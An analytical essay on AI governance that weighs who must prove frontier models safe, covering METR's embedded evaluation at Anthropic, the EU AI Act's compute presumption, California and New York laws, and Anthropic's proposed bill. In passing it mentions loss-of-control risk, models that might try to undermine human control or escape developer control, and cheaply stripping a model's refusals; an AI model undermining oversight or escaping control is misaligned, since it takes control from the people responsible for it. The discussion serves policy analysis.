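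Readers still have to take much of METR's case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but thought the decision was right, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, because doing so could increase the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions prevent anyone else from judging whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

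Even with this access, METR could not rule out a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It saw none, but its view had changed several times as it received more information.

METR's estimate did not require Anthropic to slow down. WPXI reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether the estimate influenced him.

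### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI made a similar promise. At the end of that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could meet without embedding any of them.

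Anthropic announced its first placement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

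These terms are better than those for METR's study of Anthropic's pace, a separate project that began earlier and allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. If the company keeps to the narrower terms, METR's next report should give readers more evidence.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its silence should reassure the public less than METR's would. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and won't need approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

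OpenAI had not yet carried out its plan by mid-October. Reuters had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. METR responded with its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. He prefers the arrangement to having no embedded evaluators, but calls it a pilot.

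### Who pays, who chooses and who can end access

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free access is a much weaker financial tie than a fee. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should also not own shares in the company they assess.

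Evaluators depend even more on the companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so either could avoid the organisation most likely to find a problem. The arrangements are voluntary, so a company can presumably also end them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing the access it needs for its next one, even if nobody threatens it.

It is encouraging that METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and had much deeper access by October. But Anthropic went public in November, and its new shareholders may be less willing to accept an evaluator that publishes bad news. The public would be better protected if the developer could not dismiss the evaluator.

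In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Even independent auditors need clear claims to check and agreed methods for checking them. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator can still give an informed judgement, but Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose evidence is hidden.

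## What does the law require developers to prove?

METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence but could not make the company produce more, which a regulator can do if a law gives it the power. In the EU, the developer of a model above a fixed size must prove that the model does not belong in the higher tier. In California, a developer must publish how it manages the risk and then follow what it published.

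### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts a model in its "systemic risk" tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Developers of models in this tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

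Because of the presumption, the European Commission does not have to show what the model can do. It needs only the amount of computing used to train the model, which the developer must supply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the "burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption on the developer.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them must be prepared to go to court.

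The burden does not stay with the developer at every step.

| Step | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer estimates its training compute and explains the estimate | Below the line, it keeps monitoring the total |
| Rebuttal | The developer shows that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones | The model stays in the higher tier |
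| Designation of a model below the line | The Commission shows that its capabilities or impact are equivalent | The model stays out of the higher tier |
| Reassessment of a designation | The developer gives new, objective and detailed reasons | The designation stands |
| Fine | The Commission shows an intentional or negligent breach | No fine |

### A model just over the line

Suppose a company plans a model called Plover. The main training run will take 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and generating artificial training text will take another 0.3 × 10^25. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the computing used to generate this text counts towards the total, even if the company later discards some of the text. Failed experiments and tests of the model do not count. Plover's total is therefore 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the 10^25 threshold.

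The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Plover will exceed the compute threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run starts. The company may therefore have to notify the Commission before Plover exists. It must give the compute figure to two significant digits and describe its method.

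The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in the estimate. Plover's true total could be as low as 0.92 × 10^25, below the threshold, but the company must still notify because its estimate is above the threshold.

The company can try to rebut the presumption when it submits the notification. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that Plover is well behind the frontier. The company can support this with actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as Plover's size, its training data and the tools it will use.

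Suppose the best models score 90% on a set of benchmarks. If the company forecasts that Plover will score 55% to 65%, and its past forecasts were accurate, it has a good case that Plover will fall short of the best models. If its forecast runs from 60% to 92%, Plover will probably still fall short, but the company hasn't demonstrated that it will. The Commission could then reject the company's argument without showing that Plover is dangerous or even advanced.

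The standard of proof seems high. Under the guidelines, a developer must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same phrase for large online platforms that want to escape its strictest rules. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to rebut a presumption under that law, and the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in July 2024. A court might read the phrase differently for AI models, but the precedent does not favour a developer with mixed evidence.

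It is also unclear which benchmarks would be decisive. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a simple overall measure of capability to identify the most advanced models. A common measure would stop each developer from choosing the tests that make its model look weakest. But scores would still depend on how well the developer elicits its model's capabilities, and a developer seeking a low score has little reason to do that well.

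While the Commission considers the arguments, Plover stays in the higher tier and the company must meet all its duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a delay burdens the company more than the public. To reject the arguments, the Commission must first send the company a draft and hear its reply, and it must give reasons. If it accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the company learns of the decision.

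The Commission can reverse its acceptance if Plover turns out much better than forecast or if the company left out something important. In either case, the company must notify the Commission again.

### Do safeguards count in a rebuttal?

According to the guidelines, safeguards do not keep a model out of the tier. If the company argues that Plover refuses dangerous requests and has an excellent misuse filter, the Commission will treat these as "not suitable grounds" for leaving it out. The same applies to safeguards the company only plans to add. The company can use evidence about its safeguards later, when it has to show that it has reduced the risk. OpenAI also separated a model's tier from its safeguards in 2025, when it stopped giving models a second, lower score that took safeguards into account.

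A developer could contest this in court. Article 52 lets it argue from a model's "specific characteristics", which might include refusals trained into the model. Under the guidelines, however, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. This seems the better reading, because safeguards can fail or disappear while the capabilities remain.

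A more serious problem is that the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the guidelines state that this is not a fixed level. As those models improve, a developer can more easily argue that its own model doesn't belong in the tier, even if the model is no safer. Plover might score far below the best models of 2026 and still give a novice real help with a biological weapon, yet the company would have a strong rebuttal. The Commission could then place Plover in the tier by another route, but it would have to make the case itself.

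The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk.

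An outdated threshold covers many models that are no longer close to the frontier. Each developer must then either prove that its model is not close to the frontier or accept the duties of the higher tier. This is wasteful, but a wrong presumption mostly leads to extra paperwork and testing, since the higher tier does not by itself stop a release. Raising the threshold would save this effort, but the Commission would then have the burden of proof for every model between the old threshold and the new one.

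### Designation and reassessment

Now suppose the company finds a more efficient method and trains Plover with only 0.6 × 10^25 operations, yet Plover matches the best models. The presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's capabilities and number of users. The developer's extra duties begin only when the developer learns of the designation.

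Plover stays out of the tier until the Commission has enough evidence to act, even though the developer knows the most about the model.

After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment. It must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. For example, it might show that newer models are far more capable than Plover. The Commission "may decide" to reassess, and if it keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

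Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed does not appear to have this right. If Plover had been in that position and then fallen behind the frontier, it would have to find another way to get its model's classification reconsidered.

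A customer that trains a model further can also take on these duties. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which for the larger version of Plover would be 0.4 × 10^25 operations. The new model is then presumed to be in the higher tier, and the customer must notify the Commission.

The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, and few customers will come near it. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. A customer might remove a model's refusals with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model, and this could change the risk far more than a large amount of harmless training would.

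### What the code of practice asks for

Once a model is in the higher tier, its developer must "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. As CSET notes, the Act doesn't make clear what that means in practice, but the voluntary code of practice explains it in detail.

Samwald and colleagues ask a developer to state in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks that every developer must consider (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the developer must define measurable tiers. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer doesn't run out of tiers as its models improve. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

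The developer then compares the model with its criteria and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, ability that the tests missed, and safeguard failures.

A margin can change who benefits from weak evidence. In the small trial of Heron described earlier, the estimated uplift was 15 percentage points, which is below the 20-point threshold, but the 95% interval extended 29 points above the estimate. With a margin of 29 points, Heron would pass only if the estimate were −9 or lower, meaning that novices did worse with Heron's help than without it. The developer would need a much larger trial to have a realistic chance of passing.

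The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and the developer decides both what is appropriate and how much risk is acceptable. A developer that chose a margin of 4 points instead could release Heron on the same evidence.

A developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. These requirements apply even if nobody outside the company has shown that the model is dangerous.

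Before the release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are two main parts of a safety case. The developer must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The examples let officials check whether the developer has described the test fairly.

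Under the code, the developer must produce the evidence but can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The developer therefore decides at release whether the evidence is convincing, though the AI Office can disagree afterwards. This arrangement is stronger than the company frameworks, because a regulator sees the unredacted argument, but weaker than a licence.

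### The lighter route

As described earlier, the code lets a developer do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer must meet the conditions on benchmark scores and known differences, and must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

The developer must justify the comparison in its Model Report and have detailed knowledge of the reference model. It can assume it has this knowledge of its own models, but for a rival's model it would need everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. A developer therefore can't rely on the claim that its model is no worse than a competitor's closed model.

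The lighter route is one of only two exceptions to the rule that outside evaluators must test the model, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The other is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers using the lighter route don't have to give outside researchers free access after release, or publish summaries of their framework and Model Report.

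For models that do not qualify, the code protects those researchers better than most voluntary arrangements. A developer can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against researchers who follow the rules.

The lighter route is of little use for a frontier model, which by definition scores higher than earlier models. It suits a cheaper or smaller model based on one the developer has already assessed. The code partly guards against carrying over a mistake from the older model's assessment. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. But the new model can apparently stay on the market during those six months with less evidence than usual.

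### Signing, not signing and being fined

Signing the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but does not create a presumption that it does. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign has to show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It should also expect closer scrutiny. The Commission accepts reports from such developers on how they intend to comply.

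The European Commission's AI Office could not use its full enforcement powers during the first year of these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines. It can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules.

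The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or recall in its first months with these powers. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The burden of proof moves to the Commission when it seeks to fine a developer. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must find that the developer broke a rule intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

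Suppose Heron's developer signed the code, found the risks acceptable and released the model, but the AI Office thinks the safety margin was too small. The developer already had to justify its margin. But to fine the developer, the Commission must show that its choice of margin broke the law, and the word "appropriate" gives the developer plenty of room to defend that choice. Demanding better safeguards may be more useful than a fine, because it can reduce the risk while the two sides are still arguing about blame.

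### California's vetoed attempt

California's legislature tried to put a heavier burden on developers in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of more than $100 million. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Early versions of the bill came close to requiring proof of safety. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for error and later changes. A developer that couldn't rule out such a capability had to take precautions, much as it would under Anthropic's later policy.

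Lawmakers softened the bill in August 2024. They removed the threat of perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The final text still barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly outside audit and a yearly statement of compliance. But to win a lawsuit, the state's attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had broken the law.

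Opponents argued that the bill would discourage open-weight releases because a developer can't foresee everything other people will do with its model, especially after it publishes the weights. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules instead of individual states. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

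Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

The objection about size is partly fair, and it applies equally to the EU's threshold. But it justifies adding other ways into the tier, as the EU did with designation, rather than leaving out the largest models. The worry about foresight was stronger against the early drafts, because nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. "Reasonable care" requires only that a developer do what a careful one would have done. Courts already apply that standard in ordinary accident law, although they would have had little established practice in AI to compare a developer's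 conduct with.

### Disclosure in California and New York

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, and how they decide whether those safeguards are adequate. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

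The law also covers risks before release by requiring the developer to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 does not require developers to undergo an audit or prove that their models are safe. The attorney general has to prove a violation, and can seek up to $1 million for each one. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $30 billion in annual turnover would be $900 million.

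The state's ability to prove a violation depends largely on how precisely the developer wrote its framework. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework that, before any release, the misuse filter will block at least 95% of expert attacks. If it releases Heron with a filter that blocks 93%, the state has a clear case. If the developer promised only an "adequate" filter, the same 93% is weak evidence of a violation. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive to be vague.

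The developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if the developer's framework is vague. But a developer could disclose a serious risk, explain why it accepts that risk and release the model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than SB 53 by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. The amended version drops that ban and follows SB 53 closely. It requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first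 violation and $3 million for later ones.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer that satisfied the certifier would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An injured person might then have had to overcome that protection as well as prove the case. The value of such a scheme would depend on how strict the certifiers were, and they might compete for developers' business by asking for less.

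| Measure | Disclosure | Outside audit | Proof of safety before release | Who must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan and yearly statement | Every year | No certificate in the final text, but no release at unreasonable risk | The state |
| SB 53 | Framework, release reports and incidents | Not required | Not required | The state |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Framework, release reports and incidents | Not required | Not required | The state |
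| White House accord | Not a legal duty | Promised | Not promised | Nobody can enforce it |

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 goes beyond SB 53 in one respect, by including outside auditing. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The companies also promised internal controls and a board committee.

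These promises are voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. If a company hires a weak auditor, ignores a strong one or withdraws, the accord gives no official the power to fine it or stop a release. The company also has no legal duty to answer an auditor's doubts.

A state could enforce some of this indirectly. If a company covered by SB 53 writes into its published framework that an outside auditor will review each frontier model before release, California can penalise it for skipping the review. The promise would have legal force for as long as it stayed in the framework.

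## Who should bear the burden?

When the evidence is weak, the EU's presumption favours caution, while California's disclosure law favours release. The choice between them depends on who is better placed to find out how dangerous a model is, and on whether it would be worse to be too cautious with a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

### The case for the developer

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. It knows what was in the training data, has versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and has seen unpublished test results. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. A regulator that had to prove that a model was dangerous would need to get most of its evidence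 from the company it was accusing.

The developer can also test with less effort. Heron's developer already has the weights, the tools and engineers who understand the model. An outsider has to negotiate for access and then learn how the model and tools work, which is why METR needed a team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate one number.

Another argument is that the developer creates the risk and profits from it. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they face pressure to outpace rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose Heron's developer is worth $1 billion and Heron causes $5 billion of damage. Even if the victims win in court and take the whole company, they recover only a fifth of their losses. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the developer too weak a reason to be careful.

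Finally, some mistakes are permanent. A regulator that wrongly holds Heron back can allow the release later, but if the developer publishes the weights by mistake, nobody can recall every copy.

The developer's knowledge and cheaper tests are good reasons to make it supply the evidence (the burden of production), but not to rule against it when honest, thorough evidence is inconclusive (the burden of persuasion). The arguments about profit and permanent harm do support that stronger conclusion. Someone could reasonably accept the first burden for developers and reject the second.

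### Objections and replies

Early drafts of SB 1047 came close to requiring developers to prove a negative, which they can't do. A law can avoid this by setting a standard short of certainty, such as a success rate below 10%. The harder problem is that the tests may not be good. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, warned that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks, and that standards imposed too early could be badly designed. He preferred companies to adopt rough commitments and keep improving them. This is a good argument for raising the standard as the science improves, but a weaker one for moving the burden to a regulator, who would have to rely on the same immature science to prove that a model is dangerous.

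Proving that a risk is mitigated also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. A $20 million safety case would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules of this kind would protect Anthropic and other incumbents from new competitors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects this concern to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

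One reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the rules to large developers rather than to particular models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, partly because thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date. But a small company that found a very efficient training method could then build a dangerous model without having to show that the risk is mitigated.

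A company that holds itself to a strict burden may fall behind rivals that don't. OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that its pause in September had "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The risk of falling behind is a strong objection to a voluntary burden, but it supports a legal one, because a law can bind all the companies in a country.

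Foreign companies are harder to bind. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) points out that a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. An international agreement would need a way to check compliance, and The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. How much caution the US can take depends on the size of that lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months.

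Delaying a model's release also harms people. In an interview with AEI, a Washington think tank, Bronwyn Howell argued that a new technology's benefits are uncertain too, not just its harms. If GPT-6 Cyber had been withheld, the browser flaws it found would have remained open for longer. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* adds that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access, and cause a sudden shock when the models came out. It favours evaluating models first, then staggering their release to trusted institutions. That seems a good compromise where a company controls access, but it isn't possible once a model's weights are published.

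The most difficult objection is that whoever judges whether the risk is mitigated could be arbitrary, too powerful or subject to political pressure. In June 2026, soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the US government put export controls on the company's Claude Fable model. The controls at first covered only foreigners, but Anthropic found that it could comply only by blocking everyone. The government lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's protections. In Mint's account, officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball says he thinks a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses, and would face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

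Putting the burden on the developer makes this danger worse. An official who wants to punish a company must produce evidence against its model under "release unless shown dangerous", but only has to remain unconvinced under "hold back unless shown safe". Lawmakers can limit the danger by requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and letting the developer appeal to a court. The June episode partly supports such a law, since the government acted without any agreed standard that Anthropic could try to meet.

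### How convincing must the proof be?

The costs of the two possible mistakes can set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that Heron is over the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards that turn out to be needless, the cost is *C*, which includes delay and blocked legitimate users. If it leaves out safeguards that were needed, the extra loss is *L*. Treating Heron as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of *pL*. It is therefore cheaper to treat Heron as dangerous when

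*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose needless safeguards would cost $50 million and missing safeguards would cost $5 billion. The developer should then add safeguards if the chance that Heron is over the line exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. The small trial described earlier left that chance at roughly 37%, so the developer should clearly add them. It should do so even if *L*, the cost of missing safeguards, were only $100 million, because the cut-off would then be 33%.

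"More likely than not" is the right standard only if omitting needed safeguards and imposing needless ones do equal harm. Requiring 95% confidence that a model is safe makes sense if omitting needed safeguards does 19 times as much harm as imposing needless ones. For catastrophic risks the ratio is probably much higher, so the standard should be stricter than 95%.

The rule does not determine who must produce the evidence, since either a regulator or the developer could estimate *p*. But every value of *p* other than the cut-off leads to a definite answer, so the rule removes the wide middle range in which neither side can meet a demanding standard. If everyone agreed on *p*, *C* and *L*, the default would no longer matter.

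In practice, nobody knows *L*, so experts who agree about every test result can still disagree about the tier. Suppose a larger trial lowers the chance that Heron is over the line to 2%. The cut-off equals 2% when *L* is $2.45 billion. An expert who expects a loss of $500 million gets a cut-off of 9.1% and would leave Heron in the lower tier. An expert who expects a loss of $50 billion gets a cut-off of 0.1% and would move Heron to the higher tier.

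Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the matter. If the $50 billion estimate has a 5% chance of being right, the average loss is about $3 billion and Heron moves up. If it has a 3% chance, the average is about $2 billion and Heron stays. No experiment can show whether the chance that a rare catastrophe would be that bad is 3% or 5%. A developer required to show that *L* was below $2.45 billion would therefore fail, and so would a regulator required to show that it was above. Heron's tier again depends on the default, though the dispute is now about how bad the worst case is rather than what the model can do.

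*C* is uncertain too, since nobody can estimate how much is lost when a cure arrives late. But a wrongly delayed model is usually released eventually, while the worst losses from wrongly releasing one may have no practical limit. This is a reason to favour caution for the most severe risks, though not for every risk on a company's list.

### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

In the US, a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe and effective. If the trials don't show this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse approval, even if nobody has shown that the drug is harmful. The value of this default became clear in 1960, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, considered an application to sell thalidomide. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. At the time, an application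 took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. Congress changed this in 1962, so that a new drug could be sold only if the FDA approved it.

Aircraft makers must also show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new type of airliner meets detailed safety standards before it can enter service. For large airliners, FAA guidance sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at less than about one in a billion per flight hour. But this requirement is only as effective as the regulator's review of the evidence. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

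The EU and the US chose opposite defaults for chemicals. Under REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it, a principle called "no data, no market". For most chemicals this is a burden of production, since registration is not a finding of safety. For listed substances of very high concern, companies must also justify each use.

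The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. The Environmental Protection Agency generally couldn't demand tests until it had enough evidence to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. Banning a chemical was even harder. In 1991, a court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos products, although the dangers of asbestos were well known. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can manufacture it.

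The older US law gives reason to be cautious about requiring regulators to prove that AI models are dangerous. But AI differs from these products in ways that affect the arguments on both sides.

Much of the danger arises before a model is released, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that attacks on government websites also happened during development and testing. US drug regulation offers a partial precedent, because a company must give the FDA 30 days to object before it first tests a new drug on people.

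AI models also have no single use. The FDA approves a medicine for stated conditions, but Heron might write software, plan experiments and attack networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a certificate for the model alone could soon be out of date. AI also has nothing like aviation's long record of failures, which would be needed to calculate a failure rate of one in a billion.

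Speed is another difference. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that pace, the best model of 2026 would reach the public in 2033 or later. He still thinks AI regulation should resemble that for cars, aircraft and drugs, with the FAA as the main example. Cars don't fit well in this group, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government intervenes afterwards with recalls. His comparison therefore includes both government approval before release and government action after it, as do Anthropic's later proposals.

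### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Along with that essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects that today's frontier models use about a hundred times that much computation. The objection is weaker against the June text, because a small company would not meet the financial condition.

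A covered developer would test for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse), show how it had reduced them and publish the results. An independent evaluator would review its risk report. A government agency could act if the documents were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk" of catastrophe with safeguards in place. It could fine the developer, block its next models or, in extreme cases, restrict those already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

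Developers would therefore have the whole burden of production, since a missing report is enough to block the next model, but someone else would have the burden of persuasion. If a qualified evaluator with good access concluded that it could not tell whether Heron was dangerous, the agency would have no grounds to act. An aircraft maker would not get its certificate if there were the same uncertainty about whether its plane was safe. Anthropic also gives lawmakers the options of barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk and of requiring it to go to court for any remedy.

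The draft bill that Anthropic showed congressional offices in the autumn put a heavier burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

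Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the bill for requiring such a large harm and for omitting other harms, such as fraud. The word "imminent" seems the bigger problem. With *C* at $50 million and *L* at $1 billion, the decision rule would require safeguards once the probability passed 4.8%. A judge looking for an imminent disaster would presumably require a much higher probability, and might not find one that high until the model was already in use.

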